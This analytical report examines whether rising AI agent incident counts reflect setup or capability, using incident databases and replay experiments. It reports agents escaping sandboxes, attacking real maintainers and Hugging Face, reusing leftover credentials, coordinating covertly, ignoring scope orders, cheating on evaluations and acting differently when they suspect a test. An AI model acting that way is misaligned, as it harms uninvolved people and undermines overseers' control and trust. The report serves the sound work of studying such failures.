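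Kitagawa's original problem, a change in the mix of groups, probably matters more for agents. Suppose supervised coding agents cause 10 incidents per million runs and unattended agents cause 100. If unattended agents go from 10% of all runs to 40%, the overall rate rises from 19 to 46 per million, even though neither kind of agent has become more dangerous. An analyst with only the totals could easily mistake the increase for a change in the models.

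Epidemiologists use a measure called the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure. In the invented example, there would have been 60 incidents instead of 240 if use had stayed at its old level, so the attributable fraction for the growth in use is 75%. If capability had stayed at its old level, there would have been 80 incidents, so the fraction for the growth in capability is 67%. The two add up to 142% because many of the incidents needed both changes and so count toward both fractions. The same thing happens with smoking and asbestos as causes of lung cancer among workers exposed to both.

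The attributable fraction is the most useful of these measures for deciding what to fix, because it estimates what share of incidents a single change would have prevented. But it assumes that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged. If people would have run fewer agents had the agents been less capable, the 67% attributed to capability is too low. The calculation also gives only the number of excess incidents. It doesn't show which incidents those were, and it leaves out any in which capability played a part but something else would have caused an incident anyway.

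### Reported incidents

Nobody observes the true number of incidents, so a count of reports needs one more factor:

*reported incidents = incidents × chance that somebody detects and reports one*

Suppose that in the invented example the chance that an incident is reported doubles from 25% to 50% as people become more alert. Reports then rise 24-fold, from 5 to 120. An analyst who knew that use had grown fourfold would conclude that the rate of incidents per run had risen sixfold, when it had only tripled. As well as missing some incidents, real counts include some reports of jokes, fakes or ordinary software errors.

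The number of incidents detected depends partly on things that have little to do with agents, such as how many journalists cover AI. It also depends on the two causes this report tries to separate, setup and capability. Better monitoring is a change in setup that raises the count while making the system safer, and an agent that hides what it has done lowers the count.

### What the public counts measure

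Three public counts cover the period well enough to compare. The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and the OECD runs an automated monitor of news reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives figures for both. The third count comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which searched for cases that users had posted on the social network X. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it also counts behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned.

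| Count | Period | Method | Growth | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2024 to 2025 | Human editors review submissions, mostly news | 233 to 362 a year, up 55% | None |
| OECD monitor | Monthly, to January 2026 | Language models classify news events | Peak of 435 in January 2026, against a six-month average of 326 | All news events about AI |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 | Language models screen and score posts on X | 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, up 4.9-fold | Posts flagged as possible scheming, up 1.7-fold |

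None of the three divides by the number of agent runs, hours or users.

Another problem with the AI Incident Database is that most of its entries aren't about agents. Atherton (2026), the database's editor, sorts the 109 entries added from February to April 2026 by type in *AI Incident Roundup*. Scams using faked video or audio are the largest group, with 22 entries, and only seven concern agents or coding tools that went wrong at work. The 55% rise could therefore have happened without any change in how agents behave.

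New entries are not necessarily new events either. Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for cases that the database had missed, and several of the scams he added date from 2023 and 2024. The pace of additions has also been steady. Atherton (2025) numbers the entries for August to October 2025 from 1153 to 1253, which makes 101. The numbering implies another 108 for November to January, and there were 109 for February to April. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a nearly fivefold rise over much of the same period, so the steady pace may reflect how many incidents the editors can process more than how many occur.

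In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton acknowledges that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Booth also reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Nobody could match those incidents to the right company's usage figures, even if every company published them.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* measures incidents both as a count and as a share of all AI news events. In a conference talk, its developers at the OECD (2026) reported that the count was increasing but the share remained stable. The monitor's public page describes the share as having gone down. This is evidence against treating the raw count as a measure of danger, but it doesn't show that agents have become safer per run, because a large increase in articles about AI share prices could also lower the share.

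The monitor also counts a very broad range of events. Its entries for early December 2026 include a South Korean pupil who cheated in exams with a hidden camera and AI, and, as a hazard, a speech in which the head of MI6 warned of catastrophic risks. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that language models replaced older classification software in November 2024, and that relabelling of the earlier entries is still under way. It gives the average as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another. Modest changes in the total deserve little weight until somebody explains that difference.

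### Users' own reports of scheming

The study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues is more relevant because many of its cases involve agents and it tries to correct for publicity. The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, used words for scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the plainly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

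The scoring seems reasonably sound. On a test set of 52 posts, the stronger model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5, the lowest passing score, so a slightly stricter scorer would have produced a much smaller total. The researchers also accept that it can be hard to tell an agent pursuing a different goal from one that is bad at following instructions.

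The number of posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming cannot easily account for a 4.9-fold rise in incidents. The researchers do not attribute the remaining factor of about 2.9 to any single cause. They list more capable models, wider use of agents, changed propensities and changed reporting as possible explanations. Estimating propensity, they say, requires knowing how many times a model could have schemed but did not, which their method can't measure.

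Wider use of agents seems a strong candidate for explaining the rise in incidents. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, early in the study period, and several of the published examples involve it. A shift from chatbots to agents could also have improved the evidence. A log of an agent deleting files after being told to stop is easier to judge than a chatbot's evasive answer, so more posts would pass the threshold even if the number of complaints grew slowly.

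The first and last months of the study are about four months apart. If people's reporting habits stayed the same, incidents rose faster than the use of agents only if use grew less than 4.9-fold in that time, which means doubling more slowly than about every seven and a half weeks. If the growth in posts is the right correction for changes in reporting, the threshold falls to about 2.9-fold, or a doubling every eleven weeks. Neither pace is implausible for a new kind of product, and the study has no data on use that could rule it out.

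Later figures make the trend look less steady. The study was a prototype for the Loss of Control Observatory. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. But July's total was close to the 319 that the study had found for the month to March 12. If incidents had kept growing at the winter's pace, July would have had around 2,000. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents so far that year, or somewhat over 200 a month.

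If the Observatory still counts in the same way, reports fell by roughly half between March and June, while the use of agents almost certainly did not. It is more plausible that the count depends heavily on what people choose to post than that agents became much better behaved in the spring and then worse again in July. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 of the attack on Hugging Face gave users a reason to look more closely at their own agents and to share what they found.

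A survey avoids some of these problems because its respondents include people with nothing to report. In the survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among the affected organisations, though, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers all kinds of AI and counts organisations rather than runs, so it cannot show whether agent incidents are rising faster than the use of agents. It does suggest that the growth in news stories is a poor guide to how many organisations have AI incidents.

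The 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* are closer to the subject than any of these, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. The list is useful for learning what kinds of misbehaviour occur. But METR adds cases as it finds them, so its length partly reflects how long and how hard METR has looked.

### How searching harder changes the count

Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts show how much incident counts depend on detection, because the company kept finding more incidents that had already happened. It identified the first three within a day of starting in July. They involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

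An AI agent did much of the searching, and it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident in this set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

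The known total therefore rose from zero to three to four within weeks, although no new incidents had occurred. A chart by date of disclosure would show a burst in the summer of 2026. A chart by date of occurrence would have started in April after the first search, then in January once the fourth incident became known. Incidents tend to be discovered late, so even the latest version of any such chart is likely to be missing some.

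The choice of denominator matters even more. Six affected runs out of 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000, while seven out of 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts from settings where this kind of break-in was much less likely, not because Claude had become 3,000 times safer between July and September. Epidemiologists avoid this mistake by including only people at risk in the denominator, which is why they leave men out of the rate of ovarian cancer.

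The wide search was still worthwhile because it lowers the chance that Anthropic has overlooked many other break-ins of this severity. How much it lowers that chance depends on how well the search could detect them. When Anthropic tested one new kind of monitor on the known incidents, the monitor would have caught all of them except the Mythos 5 case, which the company considers the most concerning. If the worst incidents are also the hardest to detect, even a nearly complete count can understate how severe the incidents are.

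### The figure that could become a rate

Of all these figures, the six affected runs that Anthropic found among 141,006 come closest to a usable rate. Both numbers come from the same search, and all the runs counted were ones in which such an incident was at least conceivable. To correct the rate, Anthropic would have to add the transcripts that the first search missed to the denominator and the January run to the numerator. It would also have to break the figures down by month and by model and repeat the same search at regular intervals, because a single rate can't show whether incidents are rising faster than use.

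It would help just as much to know how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, because we could then work out how often agents acted out of bounds when they had one. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, where agents always had internet access, they acted out of bounds in about 8% of runs, nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search. Much of that gap probably comes from the constant internet access, though the models and exercises also differed and the institute counted less serious actions too.

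Even a well-constructed rate would be slow to show a real change at first, because serious incidents are still rare. With three incidents in 141,006 runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs. If the next 141,006 runs produced six incidents, chance alone could easily explain the doubling. Counting failed attempts as well would help, since they are likely to be more common than successes. The invented example has ten attempts for every completed incident in its first year, and with that many more events, a real change in the agents' behaviour would be much quicker to distinguish from chance.

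## Does the misbehaviour stop when the setup is corrected?

Serious incidents are too rare for researchers to learn much quickly from their rate, but researchers can rerun an agent as often as they like. They can therefore apply the counterfactual test to configuration by keeping the model fixed, changing one feature of its environment and comparing the rates of misbehaviour. A large fall suggests that configuration was a cause. Any remaining misbehaviour comes from the model or from another uncorrected fault in the setup.

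A correction is more informative if it leaves the agent able to misbehave but changes the information available to it or what its operators have told it. Sealing the internet connection would have ended Anthropic's incidents regardless of the models' propensity to misbehave, so a rerun with the connection sealed would reveal nothing about that propensity.

Even when a correction works, it doesn't settle who was at fault, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. If a model stops attacking strangers once it is told not to, the instruction is clearly worth adding. But it may still be reasonable to expect a model to leave strangers alone without being told, as AISI did before its July test.

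### OpenAI's production setup

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI compared the short, generic system prompts it uses to test research models with the production harness and system prompt that its customers' models run with. It reports that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" under the production setup.

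OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and describes them in only a few sentences, without giving the baseline rate, the number of runs or the models tested. One passage names the harness for ChatGPT and another the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI may have run two comparisons or described one inconsistently. The word "can" also suggests that a hundredfold fall was the best result rather than the typical one.

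Still, a fall of anything like this size would be hard to explain unless configuration mattered a great deal. The production prompt for Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, but OpenAI changed the harness at the same time, so it is less clear which change mattered. If the prompt alone produced the fall, OpenAI could easily add similar wording to its capability tests. If the harness produced it by restricting what the agent could do, some of the fall may reflect lower capability. It would also help to know whether the agents still solved as many tasks, because an agent that abandons the exercise compromises nothing.

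Making each agent a hundred times less likely to misbehave can still leave a lot of risk when there are many agents. About seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would still have joined. One agent can also help the others, as on July 10, when a single agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board for the rest to use.

### What stopped Mythos 5, and what didn't

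Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes experiments that made much smaller changes. The researchers stopped an incident transcript at a chosen action, edited what the agent had just read and let it continue. A second Claude model simulated the responses to the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet. A language model then judged whether the agent still took the harmful action.

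The researchers first added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate information, at two early points in Mythos 5's run. At action 58 the model was exploring which services it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to commit to uploading the malicious package. With the signs added at action 67, Mythos 5 said that its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, whether the added signs pointed to a real internet, a fake one or neither. At action 58 the rate was between 74% and 89%, and the signs again had no clear effect. In one continuation the model wrote that it had found either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

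The researchers then added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulated service or a replica. Uploads by the original route fell to zero. In 22% of continuations, Mythos 5 instead looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

Anthropic's internal research model behaved similarly when researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. In every replay, it did not attack the systems but started searching for other targets that might be simulated. That is much better than attacking a real target, but Anthropic thinks a model with this drive to finish, and no way to abort, would be prone to mistaking another real system for a simulated one.

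Giving that model a way out worked well early in the task but less well later. The researchers changed its instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid justification. When started from the point where its assigned target went offline, it abandoned the task within four turns (steps of the model's activity) every time. When started from a later point, where its reasoning had turned to whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

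Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but lacked information about whether the attack was authorised. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead significantly less often.

The position of an instruction mattered as much as its content. The original prompts had not restricted the model to the hosts, services and accounts named in its task, so the researchers inserted a user message that did. They placed it close to the harmful actions in Mythos 5's transcript.

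| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction it would otherwise follow. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

The researchers inserted the reminder after Mythos 5 had formed its plan, so the experiment doesn't show how well a scope rule at the top of the prompt would have worked. Such a rule might have had almost no effect by the time the package went online, around 1,400 actions later, or it might have kept the plan from forming.

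### AISI's replay

In October AISI published replays of its own incident, and the results look much worse. Long runs produce more text than a model can handle at once, so an agent periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. Järviniemi and colleagues edited a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change to the open-source project.

They first removed misleading language, such as the word "personas" for real people. They then tested nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. At each level they ran 25 trials, letting Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. At the highest level, they told the agent that it was on the live public internet, that the project's maintainers were outside the authorised targets and that the attack would have consequences for real people. They also told it that nothing in the exercise used the maintainers'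 software, so the attack would not help it reach the flag.

With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, just as it had with none. Järviniemi and colleagues count preparing an attack as continuing it, so some runs may not have ended with an attempt. But the clarifications had a large effect on what the model said when the researchers asked it directly. About four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

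This is strong evidence against the most generous explanation of the July incident, that Mythos 5 attacked a stranger only because it lacked the information to know better. In the replays it had that information and could draw the right conclusion when asked.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that told the agent not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They find this concerning but note that operators would normally put such an order in the system or user prompt. The direct order still prevented most of the misbehaviour, which 16 statements of fact had not reduced. With 25 runs, the true rate of disobedience could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

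The model's answers also got worse as the attack went on. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn. Mythos 5 increasingly replied that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. Nothing it had learned seems to justify this change. A language model reviewed the new evidence in each of the 25 runs, and judged that it counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one.

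Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, like Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this mismatch between answers and behaviour depends on the question, though. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the others.

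### Why the two experiments disagree

Anthropic stopped Mythos 5's original attack with one clear sentence about reality, but AISI could not stop it with 16 such sentences. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Anthropic's unambiguous line | AISI's 16 clarifications |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the latest tool output | Spread through the agent's own summary |
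| Stage of the attack | Before the agent committed to the upload | After it had created an account and begun targeting a maintainer |
| Length of the continuation | 5 turns | Up to 50 turns |
| What counted as misbehaviour | Uploading the package by the original route | Completing, attempting or preparing an attack |
| Result | 0% | 100% |

The most important difference is probably how far the attack had progressed. Anthropic intervened before Mythos 5 had done much work on its plan. AISI intervened when the agent already had a working account, a message posted to the project and a list of next steps that still included the malicious change. A list of next steps is close to an instruction for an agent resuming work from a summary, and most of the clarifications made the plan look unwise without removing it. Anthropic's other results support this explanation, since both the scope reminder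 and the offer of a way out worked better before the model had carried on for a while.

It also matters whether the correction is an order or a statement of fact. The two experiments had similar results with orders. Anthropic's scope reminder stopped 90% of replays when it came last, and AISI's order not to attack stopped 88%. Their results differ only for statements of fact, and even there Anthropic's weaker signs that the setting was real changed Mythos 5's behaviour as little as AISI's clarifications did.

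The published results can't confirm this explanation, because the tasks also differed and neither team varied the stage, the position and the wording separately. It would be fairly easy to test. Anthropic could insert its unambiguous line just before the package went online, and AISI could put its clarifications into a new tool output when the agent first found the maintainer.

If the explanation is right, whether correcting the setup stops the misbehaviour depends on when in the run the correction is made. A tester who tries a correction only at the start will tend to blame the configuration, while one who tries it only in the middle of an attack will tend to blame the model.

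### The runs that were set up properly

AISI's original test accidentally included the same comparison, because only some of its runs had the faulty prompt that made the exercise look unsolvable within its scope. Agents also went out of bounds in properly instructed runs, so the faulty prompt was not necessary for the misbehaviour, but it may have made it more likely. Estimating by how much would require the rate of misbehaviour in each group of runs, which AISI's summary of the incident does not give.

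The properly instructed runs still had open internet access and no cyber classifiers, which gave agents whose job was to break into computers plenty of opportunity to go out of bounds. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this configuration started attacking real targets. But open access can't explain why the models differed, because every run had it. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The faulty prompts might explain part of the gap if they were concentrated in Mythos 5's runs.

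### Recurrence after repair

An operator who fixes a hole in the setup and restarts the agents is running a before-and-after test without needing a simulation. If the hole was the only cause, the misbehaviour should stop. If the agents were looking for any way out, they should keep trying, and sufficiently capable ones will eventually find another hole.

OpenAI unintentionally ran such a test in July. Agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to the shared service that supplied their software packages, and they had held that access since June 26. OpenAI discovered this on July 5 after the service crashed. That day and the next, it took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests agents could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. From July 8, agents were exploiting another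 previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet, and they had found a new way to leave each other messages.

A useful indicator would be the number of runs, or hours of agent activity, between a repair and the next out-of-bounds action of the same kind. Calendar time is a poor substitute because it ignores how many agents are running. A great many were working during the one-day gap, so it is less alarming than it sounds, and the same amount of activity might take a smaller operator months.

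If the agents misbehave again after the setup is corrected, how they do it is just as important. If they exploit the same flaw, the repair failed, and the problem is mostly configuration. If they exploit a new flaw, the repair removed one opportunity to misbehave but did not make the agents less willing to use another. They must also have had the skill to find the new flaw, so this kind of recurrence is evidence of both propensity and capability and cannot separate them.

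Agents can also get back in using what earlier agents left behind. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material from the earlier break-ins in a readable part of the package service and used it to regain administrator access. They could do this because nobody had cleaned up after those break-ins. Reusing a key takes much less skill than discovering a flaw, so an investigator who saw only this break-in might overestimate the model's capability.

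The July repair is a weak test for two reasons. OpenAI patched the service but kept using it, and software with two serious flaws may well have a third, so the setup may not have been fully corrected. The research model had also been trained while the improvised message board and the unintended internet access existed, and repairing the environment could not remove anything the model had learned from them.

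The recurrence came early enough to be a useful warning, since agents got back onto the internet three days before they first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on July 11. But an operator has to notice a recurrence before it can act on it. When a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning on June 27, OpenAI's responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Even during the July repair, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board.

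OpenAI's later response was much more thorough. It blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package service from the research environment and, on July 25, stopped all use of the research model. This was sensible, but nobody will learn which of those steps would have been enough. One repair followed by one recurrence is also very little evidence for a general indicator. The indicator would be more convincing if several developers logged their repairs and reported how much agent activity passed before the next breach.

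### What replays can miss

A model may realise that a replay is a simulation. It may then attack more readily because it thinks the target is fake, or behave better than usual because it suspects a test of its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it suspected a simulation so often. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment.

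Mythos 5 seems less affected, since it wondered about simulated tool results in only 9% of AISI's replays. A constant level of suspicion would also matter less here than in most evaluations, because it would affect the runs both before and after a correction. The comparison is less reliable when the correction itself makes the model suspicious. A summary that sets out a plan of attack and then forbids it is odd enough that a model might think it is a test of obedience. If so, the fall from 25 attacks to 3 would overstate how well such an order works in a real run.

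Researchers can make simulations more convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test transcripts that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Security exercises are a harder case because they are partly artificial even when nobody is testing the model's conduct. An agent may correctly suspect that the company in an exercise is fictional, and it is hard to find out whether it would treat a real company differently.

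Anthropic acknowledges that a model replayed from the middle of a run may misbehave partly because it is continuing harmful behaviour already in its transcript. Both teams' replays are therefore better at measuring how easily an agent stops misbehaving than how likely it is to start. OpenAI's comparison of harnesses covered whole tasks but changed many things at once. Testing whether a plain statement of scope would have prevented these attacks would require running the full exercises from the first action, in a sealed environment that looks open, with that statement as the only change.

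## Do more capable models misbehave more in the same setup?

The reverse experiment keeps the setup fixed and changes the model. If stronger models misbehave more often than weaker ones in an identical exercise, the setup can't explain the difference. But two models rarely differ only in capability, so the most useful comparisons are the few in which capability and training don't change together.

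### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic ran eight of its models through three simulated scenarios after its incidents. In each scenario, a second language model, called the auditor, simulates the systems the agent reaches and the people it meets.

The first scenario is a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which an agent did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, planting a backdoored package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second consists of coding jobs unrelated to hacking, such as data engineering and server maintenance, that an agent can't finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. The third is a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, with deliberately easy exploits so that the result depends on the agent's willingness rather than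 its skill.

The models appear here roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
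| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

In the capture-the-flag exercise, more capable models did not consistently misbehave more. The rate of severe harm nearly quadrupled between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, so the first five results alone could reasonably have been attributed to capability. But the next three models did not follow that pattern, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable of the set, did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5.

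The sandbox results are evidence against the capability explanation. Within the Opus, Sonnet and Mythos lines, attempts to leave the sandbox fell with every new release. Anthropic's own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70%, than for Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try.

Ranking the models in the table's order gives a correlation of about +0.33 with severe harm and −0.81 with escape attempts. With only eight models, the first could easily be chance. The second is less likely to be, but a model's release date reflects its training as much as its skill, so the correlation doesn't show that greater skill makes a model stay in its sandbox. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains most of the differences in escape attempts, and that the newer models benefited when it removed exploitable environments from training.

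### How far to trust the ranking

Anthropic has reservations about using these results to rank its models precisely. The auditor tries to draw out misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and they depend on how Anthropic built the auditor. The auditor also reacts to each model, so each one faces a slightly different environment, which weakens the claim that only the model has changed.

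In every run of the capture-the-flag exercise that ended in severe harm, the model had concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It was right that no real people were involved. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached this kind of conclusion less often, and were also less likely to do severe harm when they did. So the newer models' lower suspicion doesn't fully explain their improvement.

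The choice of scenario probably exaggerates Mythos 5's lead as well. Anthropic modelled the exercise on real incidents, the worst of which involved Mythos 5, so that model was likely to behave badly in it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with its own simulations. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them, while ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly. But the researchers had refined this scenario by testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate for another model might only mean that nobody had looked for a version that would make it misbehave. The researchers also consider 20 runs per model enough to show that a behaviour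 recurs, but too few to rank models.

A different test by Anthropic suggests that no single ranking of models by misbehavior exists. Researchers replayed the incident transcripts and let other models choose the next step. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 itself declined about 23% of the time. In the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined, while the much older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. These one-turn replays are poor estimates of how a model would behave in its own run, but anyone who tested only one transcript could have wrongly concluded that Opus 5 is generally more cautious, or generally less cautious, than other models.

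### AISI's July runs

AISI's July exercise used the live internet and no auditor, so it avoids some of these problems, but its samples are small. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval (a standard uncertainty range for a rate estimated from few observations) of 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 15%. The other five models had none in 44 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

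The first two intervals overlap a little, but the difference between the models is probably real if the runs were independent. If both models had the same true rate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

The runs were not independent, however. Later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so misbehaviour in one run could cause misbehaviour in the next. Suppose six of Mythos 5's nine out-of-bounds runs happened only because the agent found something an earlier agent had left behind. Excluding those six leaves 3 runs in 37, or 8%, with an interval from 3% to 21%, which would be hard to tell apart from GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. The figure of six is invented, but AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

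Leftovers from earlier runs also mean that the setup wasn't the same for every run. An agent that finds a working account can get outside the exercise more easily than one that has to create its own. Evaluators could prevent this by removing everything agents leave outside the exercise before starting the next run. If they can't, they should count each connected chain of runs as one event, which would leave very few events from July to compare.

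### A larger test of the same attack

To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models through them, with 200 to 500 runs per model. Each exercise had a defined target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, like one a long-running agent would have. The researchers measured how far the agent went towards attacking somebody uninvolved, such as the maintainer of an open-source project, with an attempt to deliver malicious code as the last stage. They also read the models' written reasoning to find out why some agents stopped.

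| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
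| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

A low attack rate can mean that a model was unwilling to attack or that it was unable to. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to carry the attack out. Giving up after failing to open an email account, for example, is not evidence of restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical barriers may partly explain why the rate rose with capability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. If so, some models were already willing to attack, and greater skill allowed them to do it. Even Mythos 5's 60% may understate its willingness, because practical barriers were the main reason it stopped in the remaining runs.

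This is the best evidence so far that capability increases misbehaviour in a fixed setup. The pattern doesn't extend to the newest Claude models, which scored 1% or less. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5, so a lack of skill can't explain its low score.

It is less certain that better values held it back. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall comes from better alignment and how much from models recognising a test and behaving accordingly. Recognising a test depends partly on capability, so stronger models could become more dangerous in real use while their measured rate of misbehaviour falls.

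GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nothing was at stake, so the rise in attack rate from 7% to 32% among OpenAI's models could be due as much to this disbelief as to greater skill. The attacks were still outside its instructions. Opus 4.8's attack rate is probably too low, since it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs before reaching the turn limit.

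### Cheating in ordinary evaluations

Supply-chain attacks are an extreme form of misbehaviour, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers a much wider range, from searching the internet for a solution to attacking the system that runs the test. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or against the rules. It used a language model to review agents' full transcripts from its hacking exercises, none of which prompted the agents to cheat.

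Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that training details, including alignment training, substantially influence cheating.

That conclusion is plausible, but a flat rate is weaker evidence for it than it looks. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model misses some cases. If stronger models cheat in less noticeable ways, the detected rate could stay level while the true rate rises. Asking the models wouldn't reliably reveal the missed cases, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and said it was wrong less than half the time.

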